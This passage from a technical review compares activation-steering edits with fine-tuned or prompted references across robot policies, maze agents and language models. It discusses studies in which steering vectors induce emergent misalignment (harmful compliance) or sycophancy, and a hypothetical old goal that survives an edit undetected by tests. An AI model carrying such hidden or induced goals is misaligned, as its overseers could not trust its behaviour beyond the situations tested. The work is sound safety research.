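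In four grocery scenes, the 16-feature edit at the first layer redirected the arm in 16 to 20 of 20 runs, compared with 19 or 20 when the unedited policy was given the other instruction. But in the scene where the edit succeeded 19 times, editing random features also redirected the arm in 5 to 14 runs. Five layers later, the best edit in the grocery scenes redirected the arm in 4 of 20 runs, while some edits in the bowl scenes still did so in 18 or 19. Edits at layer 11 failed.

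Perales Valdes and Garg chose scenes in which the instruction mattered. With no instruction, the policy completed 61 of 100 bowl tasks, presumably because it had learned what to do in each scene, so they kept only scenes where it succeeded at most 3 times in 10 without one. Testers should always make this check, because an unedited policy that ignores its instruction can't serve as an input reference.

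When an edited arm failed at the new task, it completed the old one 89% of the time, so the failed edits usually left the old goal in place rather than damaging its skills. The 20 successes out of 20 are limited evidence, because a policy that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The edited policy and the reference could therefore differ by several percentage points without these trials revealing it.

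The two researchers also copied the activations for the goal word directly from a run with the other instruction, which redirected the arm in 10 of 10 runs in both bowl scenes. Copying activations risks circularity, because if testers copied all of them from the reference, the edited policy would be the reference and they would learn nothing from a perfect match. Copying only one word's activations is informative because it shows where the network carries the goal. Copying just the goal word's activations worked up to layer 6 when the instruction named a location, but only up to layer 2 when it named an object. When the researchers also copied the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the method worked up to layer 13, so by the later layers the network had spread the information beyond the goal word.

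### An edit compared with a clearer instruction

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) came closer to measuring a distance between policies. Their version of π0.5 failed at "put the cube then the banana in the bowl" because it usually let go of the cube before reaching the bowl. It did much better with the more explicit instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl". They edited the weights so that the policy would respond to the first wording as it did to the second.

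The edit needs no training. For 72 positions in the network's input, they recorded what one part of each layer receives under the original wording and how much the layer's output changes under the explicit wording. Call the first set of records *K* and the second *V*, with one row per position. The change to that layer's weights is

Δ*W* = *K*ᵀ(*KK*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹*V*

This is close to the smallest change that makes *K*Δ*W* equal *V*, so the original wording now produces the extra output that the explicit wording produced. *I* is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the change from growing too large.

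The reference is again the unedited policy with a different input. On recorded decisions, the unedited policy's planned movement ended 8.1 cm from the one it would have made under the explicit wording. After the edit, the gap was 4.5 cm. This gives a recovery score of 1 − 4.5/8.1, or about 0.44. In full episodes, the edit looks much better:

| Episodes | Unedited, original wording | Edited, original wording | Unedited, explicit wording |
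|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Held-out | 13 of 64 | 50 of 64 | 57 of 64 |

On the held-out episodes, the edit closed 84% (37/44) of the gap in success. An edit of the same size in random directions scored 9 of 64. Part of the remaining 4.5 cm is probably harmless, since the most important decision is whether to keep hold of the cube. The edit would have looked like a partial success from the distances alone, and better than the reference from the practice scores alone.

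Other results from the same study show why it is risky to rely on recorded decisions. Abbas and Seraj put the same kind of edit in the network's final layer, where it prevented 19 of the 21 recorded early releases. It succeeded in none of 64 full episodes, because it made the gripper close at the very start in 94% of them. Another version, which changed two parts of the network, imitated the explicit wording best on recorded decisions but succeeded in 43 of 64 episodes, against 55 for the original edit. The recorded decisions came from the unedited policy's episodes, so they didn't include the situations that the edited policies got into.

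It is still unclear whether the edited policy matches the explicit wording. Their success rates on the held-out episodes did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.12), but that isn't evidence of equivalence. The numbers needed for an equivalence test are available for a smaller version of the edit, which succeeded in 54 of 64 episodes, compared with 57 for the explicit wording. In 7 episodes only the smaller edit succeeded, and in 10 only the explicit wording did. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +6 percentage points, so the smaller edit would pass an equivalence test only with a margin above 15 points.

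Part of this uncertainty comes from the simulator. Two runs of one edited policy from the same 64 starting positions had the same outcome in only 46 cases. On another task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes, but in only 8 of the same 16 when rerun. Testers of robot policies therefore need to measure how much a policy's results vary between runs. Otherwise they may blame an edit for differences that would appear without it.

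The edit also had unrequested effects. Success at picking up a pair of eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64, and success at putting the cube to the left of the bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Success at putting it to the right stayed at 0 of 32. The two increases are improvements, but if the target objective was only to read one sentence correctly, the reference for every other task is the unedited policy with its usual instruction, and the eyeglasses result is a mismatch. Developers who want credit for such gains should include them in the target objective before they test.

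### Flying robots and a reference that failed to learn

Not all work on groups of small flying robots trains new policies for comparison. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, tried to reduce collisions among eight simulated quadrotors. A classifier checked the policy's activations for signs of a coming collision. When it found any, another small network replaced the activations with a forecast of their values ten steps closer to the crash. The policy then reacted as if the danger were nearer and turned away earlier. Across 2,600 rooms, chosen because the unedited policy had at least one collision in each, editing reduced the total from 5,623 collisions to 583.

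The edited policy was compared with the unedited policy and with versions edited in other ways. The edit was meant to exaggerate the policy's representation of the danger, so this may be another case of a changed belief. The robots' task stayed the same, and an unchanged goal of avoiding collisions could account for most of the improvement.

The retrained policies are in Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. The target objective was for each group of four robots to hold a square formation on the way to its goal. A small steering network learned by reinforcement learning how to rescale and shift selected features of the original policy at each step, while the original weights stayed fixed. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the original policy on the same formation reward and also trained a new policy from scratch,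 with the same number of simulation steps for each method. A formation error of 0 means a perfect square:

| Policy | Formation error | Episodes without a collision | Robots that reached their goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Edited | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 4.715 | 0% | 0% |

This study includes more of the full test than any other here. It has a written reward, a reinforcement-learning agent, an edit to the agent's activations, and two references, one fine-tuned and one trained from scratch. It doesn't measure the distance between the policies or set an equivalence margin, which is reasonable because the researchers wanted to show that editing worked better than retraining.

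Neither reference would have been a good standard for the goal. The policy trained from scratch hadn't learned to fly safely in the steps it was given, while the steering network started with a policy that already could. An edited policy that matched the one trained from scratch would also fly unsafely. The fine-tuned policy did reasonably well early in training and then got worse. The edit reduced the formation error by 0.194 and fine-tuning reduced it by 0.081, so a recovery score based on the ratio of these reductions would be 2.4. The edited policy might fail a test of its distance from the fine-tuned policy simply because it held the formation better. Testers should check that the reference agent has learned the target objective before measuring any distance from it.

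It is also unclear whether this counts as an edit. The original weights never change, but the steering network trains on the target reward and takes the other robots' positions as input, so it resembles a trained controller that acts through the old policy's activations. A match with a fine-tuned policy would then be less surprising than a match produced by one fixed vector.

### Agents built to accept any reward

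*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* tries to build agents whose goal can be changed without further training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the field's aim as acting optimally for any reward function supplied at test time. The agent first learns about its environment without any reward. The developers then turn a reward function into a short vector *z*, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

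*Forward-backward representations* are one way to do this. They start from the *successor measure* *m*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which describes how much time the agent will spend in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, with less weight on later steps. It resembles the occupancy measure but starts from one chosen state and action. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the agent learns two functions whose product approximates it:

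*m*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)ᵀ*B*(*s*′)

The value of an action is the reward in each state, weighted by how much time the agent will spend there. Averaging over states *s*′ from the training data gives

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*m*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′)] ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)ᵀ E[*B*(*s*′) *r*(*s*′)]

The last factor depends only on the reward, and the developers use it as *z*. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)ᵀ*z*.

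Suppose *B* gives the vector (1, 0) to states at the blue box, (0, 1) to states at the red box, and (0, 0) to all other states, and each kind of box state makes up 1% of the data. A reward of 10 for the blue box gives *z* = (0.1, 0). Adding a reward of −1 for the red box changes *z* to (0.1, −0.01). If *B* had given both boxes the same vector, no choice of *z* could make the agent prefer one to the other.

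Replacing *z* is about as close as anyone has come to changing an agent's goal and nothing else, because the agent's knowledge of the environment is in *F* and *B*. Researchers usually judge the result against an agent trained on the new reward, which is the right kind of reference. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) calls this reference "supervised" reinforcement learning and reports that forward-backward agents, along with one related method, reach scores "approaching supervised RL". It treats the separately trained agents as a ceiling and compares only scores.

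Agents of this kind could help calibrate the full test. Testers could switch *z* from the red box to the blue box and measure the distance to agents trained for the blue box. If an agent designed to accept new goals fails the test, the margin may be too strict for edits as well. The result would need careful interpretation, because the agent's approximations add errors. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that forward-backward representations have "no reason to be optimal" when developers know in advance which tasks are likely. An agent given the right *z* can therefore still act differently from one trained only on that reward.

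### A full test on the maze agent

The maze agent would be a good subject for the whole test. It has only 3.5 million weights, its edits are public and easy to repeat, and its two competing destinations are visible on a map. The design below is a new proposal.

The target objective is to reach the open square nearest the top-right corner, for 10 points. Touching the cheese ends the episode, as it did when the agent first learned to find cheese, but now earns no points. The training mazes have cheese in random places, and some have loops.

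The testers train four original agents on the old objective, with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 block and a different seed for each agent. They also train four references from scratch on the corner objective, with the same network design and algorithm, and fine-tune a copy of each original agent on that objective. Both kinds of reference train until they reliably reach the corner, under a stopping rule fixed beforehand. The edit subtracts the cheese vector and adds the top-right vector, both at their natural strength. Mini's team had already used these two vectors together. The testers may adjust the strengths on a separate set of mazes but not on the test mazes.

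The testers make the main comparison at decision squares in mazes without loops. They compute the total variation between the edited agents and the references, between the unedited agents and the references, and among the references. They also record whether each agent ends at the corner, at the cheese or at neither. They should report mazes separately according to where the unedited agent was heading, because when it already preferred the corner, the edit has little to change and a match with the references doesn't show that the edit worked.

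Even a perfect result here would leave the main objection standing. In a maze without loops, there is only one direct route between any two squares. At the decision square, an agent that wants to reach the corner and an agent that can't perceive the cheese will therefore both take the route to the corner. Loops separate them. Suppose two routes lead to the corner, one of 12 steps with the cheese on it and one of 18 steps without:

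| Agent | Cheese down a side passage | Cheese on the shorter of two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Usually goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| Trained to reach the corner | Goes to the corner | Takes the longer route |
| Edited, with the corner as its goal and able to perceive cheese | Goes to the corner | Takes the longer route |
| Edited, unable to perceive cheese | Goes to the corner | Walks into the cheese |

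The edited agent may also walk into the cheese because it lacks the skill of avoiding things. The original agent never had a reason to go around cheese, so the edited agent may detect the cheese and aim for the corner without being able to steer around the cheese. Testers can check this by moving the cheese and keeping everything else the same. If the edited agent's action probabilities barely change, it isn't using the cheese's location. If they change a lot and it still walks into the cheese, a missing skill is more likely. Briefly fine-tuning the edited agent on looped mazes would show how quickly it learns the skill.

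The testers should also run the unedited agent with the cheese hidden from the image it receives but still present in the maze. If the edit only removes the perception of cheese, the edited agent should behave like this input reference. The testers should exclude the starting square from the comparison, because the cheese vector has exactly that effect there by construction. They should also check that the unedited agent can navigate mazes with loops, since its training mazes had no loops.

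Subtracting the cheese vector closely resembled hiding the cheese, so the edited agent would probably do well at the decision squares and then walk into the cheese in the looped mazes. Its developers could still say that the edit sends the agent to the corner when the cheese is out of the way, but not that it gave the agent the goal of reaching the corner.

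## Steered language models against fine-tuned ones

A language model is also a policy, whose actions are tokens, so developers can compare a steered model with one fine-tuned for the same behaviour, but few researchers do. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompting. The studies that include a fine-tuned model mostly compare scores. They suggest that a steered model can differ a good deal from a fine-tuned one, even when researchers compute the steering vector from the fine-tuned model.

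### What an edit can reproduce in principle

In a typical language model, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a gated part, which processes each token separately. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small changes to the activations entering the gated part with small changes to its weights. The gated part turns an input *h* into an output *y* in two steps:

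*m* = φ(*W_g* *h*) ⊙ (*W_u* *h*)

*y* = *W_d* *m*

Here *W_g*, *W_u* and *W_d* are weight matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry of φ(*W_g* *h*) that is close to zero suppresses the matching entry of *W_u* *h*, so φ(*W_g* *h*) acts as a gate.

Suppose an edit changes *h* by a small amount Δ*h*. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

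*W_d* [ (φ′(*W_g* *h*) ⊙ *W_u* *h*) ⊙ (*W_g* Δ*h*) + φ(*W_g* *h*) ⊙ (*W_u* Δ*h*) ]

Fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead. For the same *h*, the output then changes by

(Δ*W_d*) *m* + *W_d* [ (φ′(*W_g* *h*) ⊙ *W_u* *h*) ⊙ (Δ*W_g* *h*) + φ(*W_g* *h*) ⊙ (Δ*W_u* *h*) ]

The bracketed parts have the same form. They are equal if *W_g* Δ*h* = Δ*W_g* *h* and *W_u* Δ*h* = Δ*W_u* *h*, although it is hard for a single Δ*h* to satisfy both. The term (Δ*W_d*) *m* has no counterpart in the edit, because the edit happens before *W_d* and does not change it.

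For example, suppose *m* is a single number and the gated part has two outputs, one favouring "left" and one favouring "right". Before fine-tuning, *W_d* passes *m* only to "left", so when *m* = 2 the output is (2, 0). An edit to *h* can change the "left" output, but the "right" output stays at 0. Fine-tuning can change *W_d* so that "right" receives 0.1*m*, which makes the output (2, 0.2). In a real model, an edit to *h* might produce the same output in another way, but it would probably need a different Δ*h* for each input.

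An edit after the gated part can add the missing 0.2. Adila and colleagues place their edits slightly later, after the layer has added the outputs of both parts to its original input. In a Llama model they examined, the gated part supplied only 40–70% of the size of that sum, so an edit to its output alone would miss much of what fine-tuning can change.

They call the ideal edit at this point the *oracle*. For an input *x*, it is the difference between the two models' activations:

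δ*h*_oracle(*x*) = *h*_fine-tuned(*x*) − *h*_unedited(*x*)

Adding the oracle gives the next layer exactly the activations it would receive in the fine-tuned model. Adding it after the last layer would usually make the steered model's outputs identical to the fine-tuned model's. But computing the oracle requires running the fine-tuned model, so the match would be circular. Adila and colleagues use the oracle only as a theoretical target.

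The oracle's adjustment depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input. In the example, the oracle adds 0.2 to "right" when *m* = 2 and 0.5 when *m* = 5. The best constant is the average, 0.35, which is off by 0.15 in both cases.

### Close scores from trained edits

To get closer to the oracle, Adila and colleagues compute a correction from the activations themselves:

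*h* → *h* + *W*₂*W*₁*h*

Here *W*₁ reduces *h* to a few numbers, eight in the main experiments, and *W*₂ turns these into a correction the same size as *h*. The researchers trained both matrices at every layer on the same data they used for fine-tuning. On six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, the average accuracy of the edited models was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the edits had about 0.04% as many trainable numbers as the models had weights. When the researchers instead trained a single constant vector per layer, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points.

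These edits resemble fine-tuning much more than a steering vector made by subtracting average activations does. Training adjusts them until the model does well on the task, so they differ from fine-tuning only in where the adjustment happens. The results therefore show that activation edits can be expressive enough to replace fine-tuning on these benchmarks, but not that a researcher could get the same result by taking a direction directly from a model's activations.

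Two models can also be equally accurate but have different policies. On yes-or-no questions, two models that each answer 60% correctly could give the same answer to as few as 20% of them. The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. For the smallest Llama model, the edited version was 0.2 points below the fine-tuned one on average, but 1.9 points better on one benchmark and 2.0 points worse on another.

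Adila and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such differences. Suppose a layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is *x* for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the last weights of *F* can change the output to *x* + α*F*(*x*), while a linear edit after the layer can only rescale the whole sum to β(*x* + *F*(*x*)). With α = 3, the fine-tuned layer outputs 4 when *x* = 1 and −1 when *x* = −1. Matching the first output requires β = 2 and matching the second requires β = 1, so no single β works for both.

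In one experiment, the edits were trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. A small model's success rate rose from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. The edits look like a good replacement for LoRA by this measure, but success rates are little evidence of whether the edited and fine-tuned models solve problems in the same way.

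Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only small changes. Their experiments don't separate the benefit of the new location from the benefit of editing every layer, and they didn't study broader side effects, such as what happens when inputs differ from the training data.

### A vector taken from the fine-tuned model

Averaging the oracle over many inputs gives a constant steering vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made vectors this way and compared the steered model with the fine-tuned model the vectors came from. It is the closest matched comparison of this kind in a language model.

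They began with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples also behaves unsafely elsewhere. Using LoRA, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the unedited and fine-tuned models on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They added three times this average to layers 22 to 25 of the unedited model while it read a prompt and wrote the next three tokens.

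The researchers tested all the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT with 313 prompts and HEx-PHI with 300. They report the share of prompts that drew an answer both harmful and coherent, as judged by another language model. They also scored the harmful answers from 0 to 100 for code carryover, meaning programming content that the request didn't call for:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | Code carryover, StrongREJECT | Code carryover, HEx-PHI |
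|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 19.8% | 28.7% | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Steered | 23.3% | 35.3% | 11.4 | 14.5 |

The steered model shows more of the broad harmful behaviour than the fine-tuned one and fewer traces of the narrow task. Treating the differences between scores as distances gives a recovery score of 0.82 for harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but only 0.28 for code carryover. The two models might have seemed fairly close to a tester who looked only at the harmful answers.

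The lower carryover has a few possible causes. The researchers recorded both models' activations on programming requests, so the subtraction may have cancelled much of what concerned code. The edit also stops after three tokens, while the fine-tuned weights affect the whole answer. The carryover score covers only harmful answers, so it may partly compare answers to different requests. The score also doesn't measure how insecure the models' code is, which is the behaviour the fine-tuning trained.

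The steered model's excess of harmful answers is uncertain in this case. On StrongREJECT, the steered model gave 73 harmful answers and the fine-tuned model gave 62. In a separate comparison of layers, however, Cao and colleagues report 105 harmful answers for what appears to be the same steering setting. The difference of 32 between the two steering results is almost three times the gap between the steered and fine-tuned models. They used one training seed and one seed for generating answers, so the variation between runs is unknown.

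In all six models tested, the steered version gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one on both benchmarks, which makes the pattern more convincing. The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT. The unedited model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of prompts and the fine-tuned model to 0.6%, but steering with the vector taken from that fine-tuned model raised the rate to 20.4%, a recovery score of about −11. Something in the difference between the unedited and fine-tuned models could produce harmful answers when amplified, even though the fine-tuned model hardly produced any.

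In a control experiment that showed the opposite mismatch, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on *secure* code and took a vector from that model in the same way. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT prompts and 15.0% of HEx-PHI prompts. The steered model gave no harmful answers on either benchmark, and nearly all its answers were coherent. Steering with an averaged difference can therefore miss a side effect of fine-tuning entirely, as well as exaggerate one.

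Overall rates also don't show how the models differ on individual prompts. The steered model gave harmful answers at a higher rate than the fine-tuned one in about half of the benchmarks' 16 request categories, and it complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused.

### Choosing the strength to get a match

Cao and colleagues' tests of different strengths show how easily a tester could obtain a matching rate. They added the vector at layers 0 to 15 and varied its strength α:

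| Strength α | Coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

The fine-tuned model's rate was 19.8%. If the rate changes smoothly with the steering strength α, one value between 2 and 2.5 would reproduce it and so would another between 2.5 and 3, but the two steered models would behave very differently. Only 20% of all answers were coherent at α = 3, and only 4 of 313 were at α = 5, so the rate falls at high strengths because the model's language breaks down, not because it returns to safe behaviour.

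Adding the average difference at its actual size (α = 1) had almost no effect. Researchers had to scale it up to get the behaviour, which suggests that the average is a poor summary of what fine-tuning did. Developers who pick the strength that brings the harmful rate closest to the reference are tuning the edit on the same measure they use to test it, so they need to check other measures, such as code carryover, coherence, and which prompts each model refuses.

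### A vector that works only after fine-tuning

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that their steering vectors could strengthen backtracking in a fine-tuned model but not produce it in the base model. A model backtracks when it drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B does this, but Llama-3.1-8B, which developers fine-tuned on reasoning to make it, doesn't.

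Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model solve problems and used GPT-4o to mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They averaged the activations at layer 10 from about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points, then subtracted the average over all the sentences. They computed one vector this way from the reasoning model's activations and another from the earlier model's activations on the same text. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

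Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, and by about the same amount. Neither made the earlier model backtrack at any strength tested. Ward and colleagues conclude that the earlier model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning teaches the model to act on it.

The effect also seems to be more than a push toward one word, whereas most of the gain from Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector came from such a push. Ward and colleagues found that the vector from the earlier model didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so later layers of the reasoning model must turn the signal into backtracking.

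This result suggests a limit on how closely an edit can match a fine-tuned reference. An edit's effect depends on how the rest of the network responds to the changed activations. If the later layers learned a new response during fine-tuning, adding the signal that triggers it won't help in a model that lacks that response. The agent that had never learned to open doors had a similar problem.

This may explain why Cao and colleagues' vectors worked and these didn't. An unedited language model presumably already has the knowledge needed to answer many harmful requests, so the vectors mainly have to change whether it refuses. Backtracking may require a procedure that the earlier model hasn't learned. The two studies also used different models and made their vectors differently, so this is only a plausible explanation.

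The evidence for the limit is also narrow. Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models and measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, although their vector had a much larger effect. They failed to produce backtracking in the earlier model, but a different edit could still do it. The oracle at every layer would produce it by definition, and a trained edit like those of Adila and colleagues might too.

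### Steering away from a reasoning bias

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with fine-tuning as ways to make language models judge arguments only by their logic. Models often judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, they may accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which isn't valid.

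For each argument, they wrote an abstract version with letters in place of the nouns. They then trained a small network at each of several layers to predict a model's activations on an abstract argument from its activations on the ordinary one. When the model reads a new argument, the edit blends these predictions into its activations. Like the oracle, the edit depends on the input.

Their main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the *belief gap*, the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second, in equal numbers, has an accuracy of 80% and a score of 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56, or 56 on a scale of 100. The researchers trained the edits and the fine-tuned models only on English:

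| Model | Unedited, English | Steered, English | Fine-tuned, English | Steered, other languages | Fine-tuned, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 53.0 | 53.7 |

In English, fine-tuning was slightly better than steering for two models and clearly worse for Mistral. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which are less common in training data, fine-tuning was better for all three models. In six languages that are more widely used, including French and Chinese, it was better for Gemma and Mistral but not for Qwen. Asking the models to reason step by step scored well below steering in English.

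Steering and fine-tuning often score close to each other, but fine-tuning usually carried over better to languages outside the training data. These results can't settle which method generalises better, because Maraia and colleagues averaged the steering results over three data splits and say they ran the fine-tuning on only one.

The abstract arguments also provide an input reference, because the edit is meant to give an ordinary argument the activations of an abstract one. In English, the steered models exceeded this reference: their accuracy was between 1.04 and 1.17 times the unedited models' accuracy on abstract arguments. The training probably explains much of this, since it used only abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly and pulled valid and invalid arguments toward different targets. The small networks may therefore have learned to help judge validity, as well as to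 remove the influence of the nouns.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on one benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods for making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the request.

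Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, later compared those results with a method of their own. These are the scores on 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
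| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The simple difference of averages, the usual way to compute a steering vector, scored far below both kinds of fine-tuning. Trained edits did much better. The low score for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report scores close to LoRA's when they used labelled examples to select features.

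The trained vector scored slightly higher than LoRA on the larger model, but LoRA isn't a good reference for the behaviour. It scored 0.602, well below what a prompt achieved with the same model. LoRA was trained on 72 example answers per concept and, like the flying-robot policy trained from scratch, had probably not learned its task very well.

### How closely steering imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also looked inside the models to see whether steering acts as a prompt does. They generated an answer with an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token:

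Δ_prompt = *h*(with instruction) − *h*(without instruction)

This is like the oracle, but with a prompted model instead of a fine-tuned one. The instruction's effect varied greatly from token to token and was almost zero at some tokens, whereas a constant steering vector makes the same change at every token.

To compare an edit with a prompt, they used the relative error

‖Δ_prompt − Δ_edit‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

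where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. An error of 0 means an exact imitation, and 1 means that the edited model is no closer to the prompted one than the unedited model is. This is one minus a recovery score, with the distances measured between activations instead of policies.

Suppose an instruction shifts the activations in one direction by 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four successive tokens. A constant steering shift of 3 comes fairly close at the last token but is off by 3 at each of the others. The error over all four tokens is √28/4, or about 1.3, compared with 1 without steering, so the steered model is further from the prompted model than the unsteered one is. A constant shift of 1 reduces the error to 0.87 but hardly changes the last token, the only one the instruction shifts.

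Heyman and Vandeputte found much the same when they steered Llama-3.2-3B toward sycophancy at a single layer. The relative error rose above 1 at that layer, then fell below 1 in later layers, which apparently corrected part of the mismatch. They conclude that common steering methods are not faithful to how prompting works.

Their own method adds a vector whose strength depends on the current activations:

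*h* → *h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

The vector *z* sets the direction, while *w* and *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token. Training adjusted these values at every layer so that the activations would resemble those of the prompted model. The baseline for judging the result was how much activations differ between differently worded instructions for the same trait, which serves the same purpose as the spread across seeds. From layer 10 onward, the edited model's activations were closer to the prompted model's than the activations from equivalent instructions were to each other.

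That is the best match with an input reference in any of these language-model studies, though the match is in activations and the researchers trained the edit to produce it. The behaviour scores were also similar. On a test of three traits, "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, Llama-3.2-3B scored 92.5 with the edit and 91.5 with the prompt at the same level of coherence, while the usual steering vector scored 28.9. But a constant vector trained at every layer scored 95.8, so an edit doesn't have to vary its strength by token to produce the behaviour.

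The method worked less well for instructions about an answer's format. On Phi-3-mini, the edit trained to imitate the prompted model's activations got the model to follow 48.8% of these instructions, compared with 72.5% for the prompt. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained the edit to make the prompted model's answers more likely, the model followed 69.0%. For these instructions, a single direction per layer seems too simple to imitate what the prompt does inside the network, but the edit can still get close to the prompt's results.

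### Skills, style and goals

None of these comparisons shows that an edit gave a language model a new goal. AxBench measures whether a concept appears in an answer, which is a matter of topic and style. Adila and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed tasks, and Maraia and colleagues improved a reasoning skill. Backtracking is a method that a model can use to pursue many goals.

Cao and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to goals because it concerns what a model will do across many subjects. But both of their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model that does whatever anyone asks would score as badly as one that has harm as an objective. The control model, which was trained to write secure code, also complied more often. That training is unlikely to give a model a harmful goal, so the result supports the simpler explanation that the models just became more compliant. A better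 test would use ordinary requests in which the model could cause harm that nobody asked for.

Earlier research gives another reason to keep the two apart. Cao and colleagues cite work on models fine-tuned on insecure code that gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions but could still refuse direct requests for harm. A vector that removes refusals might match such a model on one kind of prompt and not the other. Refusal can also return after further training, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

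Sycophancy could be a learned style, such as opening answers with praise, or a goal, where the model chooses whatever it expects to please the user. Models of the two kinds would behave alike on most questions. To tell them apart, testers could have a user say that flattery annoys her and that she wants to hear what is wrong with her business plan. A model with the learned style would probably praise the plan anyway, while one that aims to please would criticise it. Comparing a steered model with a fine-tuned one on such prompts would come much closer to testing for a changed goal than comparing the average sycophancy scores a judge gives their answers.

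## Matching behaviour with different internals

Suppose an edited agent goes to the blue box in every test building, just as agents trained for the blue box do. Its developers can conclude that the edit changed its goal only if matching behaviour is enough to show that.

### An old goal that the tests miss

That premise may be false, because testers can run an agent in only a finite number of situations, and the old goal may survive in the network and control behaviour in others. A fixed steering vector could easily cause this. Suppose the agent goes to a box of whichever colour has the higher score in its network. The blue score is 1, and each red box in view adds 3 to the red score, so the unedited agent prefers red. The edit subtracts 4 from the red score. With one red box in view, the red score is −1 and the edited agent goes to the blue box. With two red boxes, the red score is 2 and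 it goes to a red box. If no test building contained more than one red box, the edited agent would match its references in every test, however many buildings the testers tried.

A defender of the test can reply that an old goal makes no practical difference if it doesn't affect behaviour in any situation. If a goal is an objective that predicts what an agent does, then the old objective is no longer one of the agent's goals, whatever researchers find in the network. This is a good reply, but it requires the two agents to behave the same way in every situation, and the testers have seen only a sample.

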